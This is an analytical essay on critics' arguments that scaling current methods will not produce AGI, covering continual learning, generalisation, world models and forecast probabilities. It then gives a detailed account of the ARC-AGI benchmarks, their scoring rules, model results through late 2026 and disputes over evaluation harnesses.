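Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project all assumed that developers will reach AGI once they have enough effective compute. A varied group of critics disagree. They think people have abilities that current AI lacks and that more computing power will not produce, so AI could keep improving for years without becoming AGI. Their case has four premises:

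1. AGI requires certain abilities, such as learning a new job from a few weeks' experience.
2. Present methods do not produce those abilities.
3. Scaling, meaning more data, chips and training of the same kind, will not produce them either.
4. Finding methods that do will take an unknown and probably long time.

The first three support only the conclusion that AGI needs new methods. A date well after 2029 depends on the fourth, which gets the least argument. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, focuses mainly on what AGI requires. AI researcher Yann LeCun, reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton and Gary Marcus mostly argue that scaling will fail. LeCun and Sutton have also founded companies to find the missing methods, so they must think the search has some chance of succeeding.

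The essay *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, published in November 2025 as "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", depends on all four premises. Its author puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 0.1%.

### Learning from little experience

The essay's main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaStar first imitated a large collection of human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The essay compares this with an imagined professional who has played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, or 23 years of play in total. Even with that exaggerated amount of practice, the human would have learned over 2,500 times faster.

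The size of the gap depends on what one counts. A player with 10,000 hours of practice has played for just over a year, which raises the ratio to about 50,000. But DeepMind said that each agent in AlphaStar's first version, which beat two professionals, had played for up to 200 years. That lowers the ratio to about 175, which is still large.

One reply is that a human learner starts with skills and knowledge that an untrained model lacks. Someone who opens StarCraft for the first time can already see, read and plan, and knows that soldiers shoot and buildings cost money. Karpathy has compared pretraining to a crude form of evolution. On this view, the huge amount of pretraining gives a model its starting abilities, and the fair test is how quickly it then learns something new. The analogy is imperfect because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to store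 what a language model knows. Evolution seems to have given people a very good way of learning, which the critics say AI lacks.

Another reply is that a developer can afford to train a model on a thousand times as much experience as a person needs, because it can train the model once and run millions of copies, whereas a law firm has to train every new lawyer separately. The essay's author answers that for many skills the experience isn't available at any price. Hardly anyone records psychotherapy sessions or private business negotiations, and some factory tools appear in no videos.

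Conditions also change. Some leading StarCraft players believe that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the few hundred opponents at its level played it repeatedly and worked out how to beat it. Go provides firmer evidence. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program using a trick that researchers had found by training another program to attack it. The Go program could not adjust during the match. Its developers later trained it against the trick, but attackers found new variants.

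Slow learning is therefore a serious handicap where records are private or conditions change faster than developers can retrain their models. It matters much less in programming, where records are plentiful and an agent can generate its own practice.

### Learning on the job

Patel (2025) gave the best-known version of the argument about continual learning. He spent more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays for his podcast, and rated them five out of ten. His human editors also started out imperfect, but they noticed what worked and improved, whereas a model stays as it was on the first day however much feedback it gets.

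Patel compares someone using an AI model to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one failed attempt and writes instructions for the next, who has never touched the instrument. No instructions, however polished, would produce a good player. In June 2025 he would have bet at even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

Developers can't simply leave training switched on, because training a model on new examples can undo what it learned from old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a tiny model might have two parameters, *a* and *b*. It outputs *a* + *b* when both of its inputs are on, and *a* when only the first is on. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, it correctly outputs 2 when both are on. If it is then trained to output 3 when only the first is on, *a* rises to 3, and the output when both are on becomes 4. Changing *b*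 to −1 would have made both outputs correct, but *b* doesn't affect the output in the new example, so training on that example leaves *b* unchanged.

Developers reduce this forgetting by mixing old examples in with the new ones. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article on the news site Transformer, describes another common method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of extra ones. This works for modest changes but not for large new skills. Google has gone further with a design called Nested Learning, in which some parameters change quickly and others slowly. Its test model, HOPE, forgot less than standard models, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the work was not a breakthrough.

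Sutton thinks the problem is "totally curable". In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he proposes giving every parameter its own learning speed, so that a new example changes only the right ones. He also proposes regularly adding fresh random units that can take on new knowledge. Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, doubts that developers could add this to an existing model and thinks they would have to train a new one from the start.

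Sutton's deeper reason for wanting continual learning is what he calls the big world hypothesis. The world contains other minds and is far more complex than any single mind, so every agent has to work with rough approximations and adjust them to its own situation. No training set or simulator, however large, can provide all of those adjustments in advance.

The main reply is that notes may be good enough. A model learns during a conversation, and Patel found that its suggestions improved after he had rewritten a few paragraphs. A harness can save such lessons, as in GPT-6 Astra's notes on ARC Prize's games. But Patel found that a coding agent would undo an improvement he had made with it, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. He expects summaries to work worse outside software, where more of the knowledge goes unwritten.

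The saxophone example makes his case look stronger than it is, because playing the saxophone is a physical skill and AGI here means matching humans on cognitive tasks. Much office work already relies on written instructions and records. But some cognitive skills are also hard to write down, such as an editor's sense of what an audience enjoys.

Developers can also update models often. Javed acknowledges that Cursor, a coding tool, has retrained its autocomplete model on data from many users at once. He objects that this teaches every copy the same thing, when a user may want to teach their own copy something specific. In a comment on Patel's essay, a co-author of *AI 2027* expected weekly and later daily updates to lead gradually to real continual learning, and gave even odds that it would arrive by the end of 2028. Greenblatt replied that a model could learn much as people do, by noticing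 when something has gone well or badly and adjusting. He thinks models are worse than people at judging their own work and at learning from each result, but that these are differences of degree and are shrinking.

Greenblatt also estimated how much AI could learn if the gap closed. He puts the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, so a training run of 10^27 operations at human efficiency would amount to more than 3,000 lifetimes of learning. Patel, who thought the lack of continual learning would delay AGI, agrees that gaining this ability would be transformative, since copies doing different jobs could pool what they learned. AGI could therefore arrive abruptly once AI can learn continually.

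### Going beyond the training data

In the late 1990s Marcus trained a small neural network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which always end in 0. Given an odd number such as 1111, it output 1110. A person would see the rule and copy the last digit too, but the network produced a 0 because that digit was always 0 in its training examples. Marcus has argued ever since that neural networks do well on inputs similar to their training examples and fail unpredictably on less similar ones, and that AI needs explicit rules and symbols as well.

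In a 2019 paper, Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. High scores on familiar tasks may reflect only how much training data a system's developers used. ARC Prize bases its definition of AGI on Chollet's definition of intelligence.

The strongest support comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped build language models. He told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes companies that build practice environments to teach models to use web browsers or make financial spreadsheets. He argues that if models will soon learn such things for themselves, the practice is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close.

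A third possibility is that developers train AI in enough skills for it to do most AI research, and it then finds a better way to learn. *AI 2027*'s co-author relied on this possibility in his reply to Patel.

The "frozen skills" essay makes a stronger claim, that no language model had produced an idea that was both new and correct in any academic field. It doubts that even a million times more data and computing power would change this. Six months later, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. Wiblin explains that the model listed the possible ways to attack the problem and worked through them until one was left, using a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. He did not count this as a flash of insight, because all the ingredients were already in the literature. But most human mathematics works this way too, and after the geometry result, the claim that models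 can't produce new knowledge is no longer tenable.

This counts less against Sutton's position. He points out that in mathematics, as in Go, the rules are given, so a program can always work out what each step leads to and check the result. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports his view that generative AI can imitate but can't evaluate its own output, and so can't make real discoveries. Software such as Lean provides that evaluation in mathematics, but nothing comparable exists for a business strategy or a theory of history.

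### World models and learning from video

A world model lets a system predict the consequences of its actions. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models lack one. 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, a Taiwanese report on a 2026 interview, gives his example of someone who asks whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Many models recommended walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to get there too. LeCun says this is because they reproduce how people talk about consequences without simulating them.

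He thinks video could teach AI what text can't, but learning from video is much harder. A language model chooses the next word from a list of perhaps 100,000 and can give each a probability. A small grey image of 100 by 100 dots, each with 256 possible shades, can take

256^10,000 ≈ 10^24,000

different forms. No model can list them all, and many could plausibly come next. If you push an open bottle of water, you know it may fall, but not which way or where each drop will land. A model trained to guess every dot tends to produce a blurred average of the possibilities.

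LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which turns each image into a short abstract description and predicts only the next description. The system can then compare possible actions by their predicted outcomes and choose the best. LeWorldModel, a small JEPA system from March 2026 with 15 million parameters, succeeded 96% of the time at pushing a block into position and planned up to 50 times faster than earlier methods. This result shows that the idea works in a small, controlled setting, but many rival ideas have worked in such settings too.

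In October 2026 LeCun was still making the same case. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) quotes him on robots that can't do what a ten-year-old can, and on cars that can't fully drive themselves although teenagers learn to drive in a few hours. (The teenagers also bring some 17 years' practice at seeing and moving.)

These examples are good evidence against AI that can do everything a person can, including physical work. AGI here covers only cognitive tasks, so LeCun also needs to show that desk work depends on the same understanding of the physical world. Some of it does, such as designing a machine or judging a building plan. Work on contracts, accounts or software depends on it much less. LeCun himself would leave code, mathematics and documents to language models and use world models for the rest.

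### Planning at several levels, and reliability

People plan in layers, which researchers call hierarchical planning. Someone offered a job in another city decides whether to take it, then looks for a flat, then phones a landlord. They don't work out what to say on the phone before deciding about the job. In a July 2026 lecture, Sutton said that a proper model of the world should let an agent answer questions like "will I be happy if I take this job?" (reported in Hu, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*). He wants an agent to invent its own intermediate goals, learn a skill for reaching each one, and plan in terms of those skills.

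Sutton told Sequoia Capital that nobody in AI has yet built a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. Taken literally, this is wrong, because DeepMind's MuZero learned models of Go, chess and dozens of video games and used them to search for good moves. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it has discovered itself, is easier to defend, because MuZero plans one move at a time.

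Language-model agents write plans with steps and substeps, carry out a step, and revise the plan if it fails. LeCun objects that they choose the plan that sounds best, when they should choose the one with the best predicted result. This difference matters most when a mistake would be serious or irreversible. An agent that can run a program and see what breaks doesn't need to predict everything first.

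Reliability is a separate problem because a system can have every ability on the list and still use them erratically. Sutskever said in 2023 that if language models disappointed economically, unreliability would be the most likely reason. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps finishes only 37% of 100-step jobs. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes, it finishes 90%. Reliability can therefore improve a great deal without any new theory, if the agent can recognise its mistakes.

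### From missing abilities to a probability below 0.1%

The "frozen skills" author draws the most confident conclusion from these arguments, putting the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in 1,000. The author's best guess may be below one in 10,000. In a later footnote, the author puts the chance before the end of 2034 below one in 5,000.

The essay gives five reasons why scaling will fail. Three have come up already: missing data, changing conditions and the lack of new ideas. The fourth is that models can't learn from video as they do from text. The fifth is that scaling runs into physical limits. The philosopher Toby Ord calculates that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already have would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year, for a modest gain.

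In April 2025 the same author had predicted that on 1 January 2030 AGI would neither exist nor be imminent. The prediction was based partly on how models performed at the time. They scored below 5% on ARC Prize's second set of puzzles, which people find easy, and sometimes treated an event in 2025 as the cause of one in 2024. Companies also seemed to have profited little from using AI. The author also cited the cautious dates given by experts and superforecasters, the calm stock market and the many earlier predictions that had failed, and described the people who expect AGI soon as an insular community whose members encourage each other to predict ever earlier dates.

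Readers replied that ARC Prize had picked puzzles that current models failed, so low scores within weeks of the launch meant little and might jump. The scores did jump, and Astra has since done well on a newer, harder test. The complaint about insularity is fairer, because the well-known forecasters rely heavily on one another, but it only weakens their agreement as evidence for an early date.

Even someone who finds the whole case persuasive should allow for a mistake in it:

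P(AGI by 2032) = P(case right) × P(AGI, if right) + P(case wrong) × P(AGI, if wrong)

Suppose AGI by 2032 is impossible if the theoretical case is right and has a 5% chance if it is wrong. To put the overall chance below 0.1%, the author must be more than 98% sure that the case is right. That is too much confidence for a chain of arguments about an unfinished technology, and the claim about new ideas failed within six months.

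The essay's odds of one in 1,000 also conflict with one of its own footnotes. There, the essay says of learning from video that "we have no idea when it will be solved", and it doesn't object to people who say the same about AGI. Having no idea is a reason to spread probability over many years, including the next few, so it can't justify odds that low.

### A proof that humanlike AI is intractable

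Iris van Rooij and colleagues go further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), arguing that no method, present or future, can learn humanlike intelligence from data in a feasible amount of time.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. She must find a program of limited size that responds to situations as a person might, noticeably more often than chance. They prove that a fast general method for finding such a program would also solve a class of problems known as NP-hard. Every known method for those problems can take exponentially longer as the problems get bigger, and nearly all computer scientists believe that no fast method exists.

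Michael Guerzhoy published a rebuttal the same year. The proof covers learning from any pattern of behaviour the engineer could be given, including ones designed to be as hard as possible. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, and nobody has shown that it is among the hard ones. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "humanlike" precisely and account for the patterns that a given learning method finds easy.

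Neural networks illustrate the objection. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved decades ago that training even a three-unit network is NP-hard in the worst case, yet developers routinely train networks with billions of parameters, because the data they care about are not the worst case. Language models already predict human writing far better than chance. A system that could do every cognitive task would meet the definition of AGI even if it were a decoy that only looks humanlike, as van Rooij and colleagues would call these models. Their theorem also applies equally to 2029 and 2129, so it is no help in choosing between dates.

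### Coding agents arrived without the missing abilities

Patel published his interview with Karpathy on 17 October 2025 as "AGI is still a decade away". Karpathy thought the remaining problems, including continual learning, were "tractable" but "still difficult". Two months later, coding agents had changed his mind, and he wrote of a "powerful alien tool".

Claude Opus 4.5 was the tool that changed most minds. Programmers reported that it could work alone for 10 or 20 hours, building whole games and apps from one short prompt. Yet Wiblin noted that nobody had visibly solved any of the supposed obstacles.

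This is the best evidence against the critics, because several of them had expected agents to stay unreliable until someone solved those problems. But it mainly refutes the claim that agents couldn't be useful before then. Karpathy's message was about programming, and agents with fixed parameters turned out to be good enough for that when the task was well specified. Nobody had shown that they were good enough for every cognitive task, and in July Wiblin still thought sample efficiency, generalisation far from the training data and original insight might be essential abilities that current methods don't provide.

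He also asked how much reinforcement learning on checkable tasks like code improves a model at work that can't be checked, which nobody outside the AI companies knows. If the benefit spreads widely, more of the same training might be enough. If not, AI could become superhuman at programming while still being mediocre at management.

### How long new methods might take

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts for the sake of argument that language models can't become AGI and asks how long a replacement would take. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that expects something to last about as long again as it already has. If the last comparable advance was *T* years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is

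t / (T + t)

Researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind language models, nine years ago. The chance of an equally important advance in the next three years is therefore 3 / (9 + 3), or 25%. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which is about 16 years old, the chance reaches 25% in just over five years.

The post also argues that a new method would spread quickly. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but developers spent much of that time building up computing power that they now have. Javed is less optimistic, although he is trying to develop the new method himself. He expects any fundamentally different approach to perform worse at first, and thinks large companies can't accept that because they have products to sell. Patel notes that OpenAI took two years to get from GPT-4 to its first reasoning model, even though the idea behind it, training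 models on checkable problems, seems simple.

Lindy's law uses no information about AI except the dates of past advances, and the answer depends on how many more AGI needs. The "frozen skills" author has listed six unsolved problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. If each had an independent 25% chance of a solution by the end of 2029, the chance of solving all six would be

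0.25^6 ≈ 0.02%

If one advance solved them all, the estimate would be 25%. The right figure is probably somewhere in between, because several of the six overlap. For example, a system that learned as efficiently as a person would need less data, adapt to change and probably generalise better. This estimate covers only the route through new methods, so any chance that existing methods are enough should be added to it.

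### The critics in late 2026

| Critic | Ability said to be missing | Latest position | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | World models and planning by consequences | 2026: everyone will see the need for a new approach by early 2027, though a solution may take longer | 鉅亨網 |
| Richard Sutton | Continual learning and self-made abstractions | July 2026: AGI may take 5, 10 or even 20 years | Hu |
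| Dwarkesh Patel | Learning on the job | November 2026: AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Patel |
| François Chollet | Learning new skills efficiently | September 2026: ARC Prize declines to call Astra AGI | ARC Prize |
| Gary Marcus | Generalisation and explicit reasoning | November 2026: the Riemann proof is amazing but is not AGI | Marcus |
| "Frozen skills" author | Sample efficiency and generalisation | November 2025: less than 0.02% before the end of 2034 | *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* |

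LeCun has not softened his view of language models. He told Wired that they are getting very good at code but are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. His company, AMI, has raised $1.03 billion to build world models instead.

Sutton rejects current methods almost as completely, but his range starts in 2031. Patel has changed his view the most, since in December 2025 he still thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. The critics agree much more about what is wrong with current AI than about when AGI will arrive, and few share the "frozen skills" author's confidence about the date.

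### What would count against each premise

If AI with fixed parameters did whole jobs for months at a time, including in fields where the rules change and the knowledge is mostly unwritten, AGI would not require continual learning in the critics' sense. Programming is too easy a test because programmers write down so much of what they know.

The claim that present methods lack these abilities is the easiest to test. Researchers can give people and AI the same unfamiliar task and the same amount of practice, then compare how fast they improve. The AI must not have trained on similar tasks, and its harness must not be designed for them.

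To find out whether scaling helps, researchers would need to repeat such a test on successive models built in the same way. If each larger model needed less practice than the last, scaling would be improving sample efficiency, which would count against the critics. So would evidence that training only on mathematics and code makes models much better at work that nobody can check automatically. LeCun has set a deadline of late 2027 for his version of the argument. He will have been wrong if leading developers are still making rapid progress with language models then and few of them see a need to change course.

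The premise that research is slow would be hard to defend if a method such as Nested Learning or Sutton's went from a small test model to a leading commercial one within a year or two, and users found that their own copy improved at its tasks every week. Showing only that a model forgets less would not be enough, since researchers have done that for years.

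## Controlled tests of learning a new task with little instruction

ARC Prize runs the best-known tests of how efficiently people and AI learn an unfamiliar task. On its newest test, the leading models' scores rose from below 1% in March 2026 to between 97% and 100% in November. Part of the rise came from software that let the models keep more of their own reasoning.

### What a fair comparison requires

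A fair test of whether a person or a language model learns a new task faster has to control novelty, prior knowledge, instruction and practice. Suppose the task is a card game. If researchers choose an existing game, its rules and several strategy guides are probably in the model's training data, so they have to invent a new one and keep it off the internet. If the new game resembles poker, anyone who knows poker starts ahead. If the researchers explain the rules, they won't find out whether either player could have worked them out. And if the model plays a hundred hands for every one the person plays, a win for the model may show only that practice helps.

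Studies differ widely in how much practice they allow. *VISTA* (2026) describes a collection of video games called AI GameStore, in which 106 people each had two minutes per game. A model that played for an hour would be compared with people who had very little practice. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), people had about 20 minutes per game and could take longer. A tutorial taught them the buttons but not the rules or the goal.

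Nobody can fully equalise prior knowledge, so the best researchers can do is choose tasks on which specialised knowledge doesn't help.

### The grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

François Chollet released the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle has a few pairs of small coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Because every puzzle has a different rule, memorising answers doesn't help.

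People need about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In a 2020 competition, the best of 913 teams solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written rules. Language models did badly for years, even as they grew larger. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) records the first strong result by a reasoning model, five years after the test appeared.

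ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles of the same type, which take people about five minutes. The winner of that year's competition scored 24%. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

These scores are hard to interpret, because the models may have practised extensively on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the successful ones, millions of times over. After that much practice, the model has very little left to learn from each new puzzle. ARC Prize suspects that something like this has happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning matched numbers to colours exactly as ARC puzzles do, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

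### ARC-AGI-3: games without rules or goals

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reactions don't help. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. In one game, the player has to discover that one key rotates a bucket, that another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the corner of the screen.

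Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned. To limit the value of prior knowledge, the designers used only basic ideas, for example that objects persist, fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions like green for "go".

As a practical test of novelty, they also considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 back. It tests commercial models on 55 of these, the "semi-private" set, and reserves the other 55 for its competition.

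To measure human performance, ARC Prize brought 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. Each person had 90 minutes, with one attempt of up to 30 minutes at each game. They earned $115 to $140 for the session, plus $5 for each game they solved. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of about ten people finished every level.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that each game can be solved by at least one person. Most people can't solve all of them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played the easiest game finished it, but only two of the 14 who played the hardest did.

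### How ARC Prize scores a level

The score depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with people who are also playing for the first time. The technical report gives this formula for one level:

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the human baseline. Only moves that affect the game count, so the AI can think for any length of time between them. As written, the formula allows a maximum of 1.15², or 132%, but the report's text and ARC Prize's current rules set the maximum at 115%.

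Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth 5/15. The game score can't exceed the combined weight of the levels the AI completed, so playing the early levels very well can't make up for missing the last.

Suppose five people complete the third level of such a game, in 22, 30, 40, 55 and 90 actions. The baseline is the median, 40. If an AI needs 50 actions, its score for the level is

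(40 / 50)² = 64%

and the level adds 64% × 3/15, or 12.8 points out of 100, to the game score. If the AI needs 25 actions, it gets the maximum of 115%. ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the baseline, so the lowest score for a completed level is (1/5)², or 4%.

At launch, the baseline was the second-best player's action count, which in this example would be 30, so the AI's 50 actions would earn only 36%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline switched to the median on 14 April, and the maximum score for a level rose from 100% to 115% at the same time. ARC Prize had found that one lucky early choice could decide who set the baseline. It reported that the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point overall.

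On the forum LessWrong, the user momom2 said that contrasting "100% human-solvable" with below 1% for AI was like p-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. The complaint has some merit, because the human baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. That estimate narrows the gap from 100-fold to about 50-fold, but the models still did very badly.

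### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, and the best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. A player who finished only the first level of every six-level game, as efficiently as the baseline, would score 1/21, or 4.8%. The models therefore rarely finished even the first level without wasting many moves.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded games to find out why the next models did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often identified what a key did but not what it was for, and they mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout. They could also win a level for the wrong reason, as when Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, and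 the model never recovered from its mistake.

Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5% at the start of June, after ARC Prize had rewritten its prompt to encourage models to carry notes from one turn to the next. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, retesting the earlier models would have cost about $40,000, so the scores before and after this change aren't strictly comparable. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

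From September, ARC Prize reported results in two harnesses. Its standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets them keep only the notes they write. The "provider adapter" harness uses each company's own memory features. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the newest models' scores in both. All scores in the table are for the semi-private games.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness | Reported by |
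|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| By May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – | ARC Prize |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5%, with the new prompt | – | ARC Prize |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – | ARC Prize |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – | ARC Prize |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
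| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | Faisal; ARC Prize |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.1%, harness not stated | ARC Prize |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |

ARC Prize's list of results doesn't label the harness used for each score. Fable 5.2's 97.7% presumably comes from the provider's harness, because the model's standard score is much lower.

Many smaller models still fail almost completely. In the same list, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, a DeepSeek model scored 5.8%, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, which had scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, scored 2.6% in November. These models may also have used a harness that lowered their scores, but the gap between Inkling's two scores fits ARC Prize's suspicion that models have practised the older puzzles.

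GPT-6 Astra was also efficient. ARC Prize found that, in the provider's harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level. ARC Prize also found that once the best models understood a game, they generally played it about as efficiently as people did. It had expected AI to need much more exploration than people, even once it could finish the games.

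### The dispute over memory

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could help solve open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on simple-looking games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

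The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record holds at most 42 screens. Some levels take people 50 actions, which means the harness could drop the start of a level before a model reached the end.

OpenAI changed two settings that it already used in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, replaced old parts of the record with a summary instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

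This probably also explains some of the failures that ARC Prize found in the spring. In those games, GPT-5.5 sometimes produced the right idea but then went back to guessing whether the game was Tetris or Pong. An inability to learn could cause this, but a player whose thoughts were erased after every move would behave the same way.

Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he objected to harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He considered general settings fair if every customer could use them and ARC Prize reported both the settings and their cost.

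The headline claim was weaker because OpenAI's 38.3% came from the public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% came from the semi-private ones. In the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder, naming the private games in its technical report and the public ones in its testing policy.

A worse comparison spread in September, when news reports set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this comparison without mentioning that the harnesses were different. In the standard harness, scores still rose eightfold in two months, from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, and a change of harness can't explain that increase.

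Astra's scores at different settings show how much memory matters. With private reasoning turned off, it still scored 96.7% in the provider's harness. In the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with private reasoning off but only 17.5% with a little, which is surprising if more thinking helps. Perhaps with private reasoning off, Astra did its thinking in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

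### Whether the model or the system did the learning

ARC Prize was measuring learning during play, not whether it lasts. Astra's parameters stay fixed in both harnesses, so it learned nothing if only lasting changes to the model count as learning. But by that standard, a person who works out a game in ten minutes and has forgotten it a month later didn't learn much either.

The provider's harness gives the model no hints about the games. It preserves the model's earlier thoughts, just as the human testers could remember theirs, so 99.9% seems the fairer score for comparing AI with people. The standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, because every company's models run under the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should manage with only its own notes.

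Other harnesses contribute more. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema. It has the model identify the objects on the screen, write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. In July, Schema scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% on the semi-private games in the official harness.

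Zeng and colleagues didn't change the models, so Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 already had most of the necessary skills. But people had worked out how an agent should investigate an unknown game and built that method into the harness. They also used a stronger model to rerun games that had gone badly, and kept the better score. The 99% score is good evidence of what a well-designed system can do, but weaker evidence that a model can learn a new kind of task by itself.

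A harness can also fit some games much better than others. ARC Prize asked researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Similarly, the competition's winning entry on ARC-AGI-3, which scored 72.56% according to Faisal, isn't directly comparable with the commercial models' scores, because its makers knew what kind of test they were preparing for.

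Some of the early failures may also have had little to do with learning. The models received each screen as thousands of numbers, while people saw a picture. *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five public games to text, with short strings in place of grids. People needed a median of 23 steps on these versions and Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 24, although a preview of the same model had scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3. The comparison is rough, because it used the best attempts on each side and the text versions couldn't reproduce all of the spatial puzzles.

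*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) also identifies perception as the main obstacle. Its agent cleared 143 of the 183 public levels in one run, typically using 77% as many actions on those levels as the human baseline. ARC Prize disagrees that the format was to blame, because Opus 4.6 did so well on one game with the Duke harness. But that harness let the model analyse past screens with code, which may have helped it see them as well as remember them.

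The remaining doubt is whether Astra had practiced on similar games. If OpenAI trained it on thousands of invented puzzle games, its low action counts partly reflect experience that the human testers didn't have. The private games are meant to differ from the public ones, which limits the benefit of training on imitations of the public games, but an AI company can also invent different games. People have experience with video games too, though nobody has played thousands designed to resemble this test.

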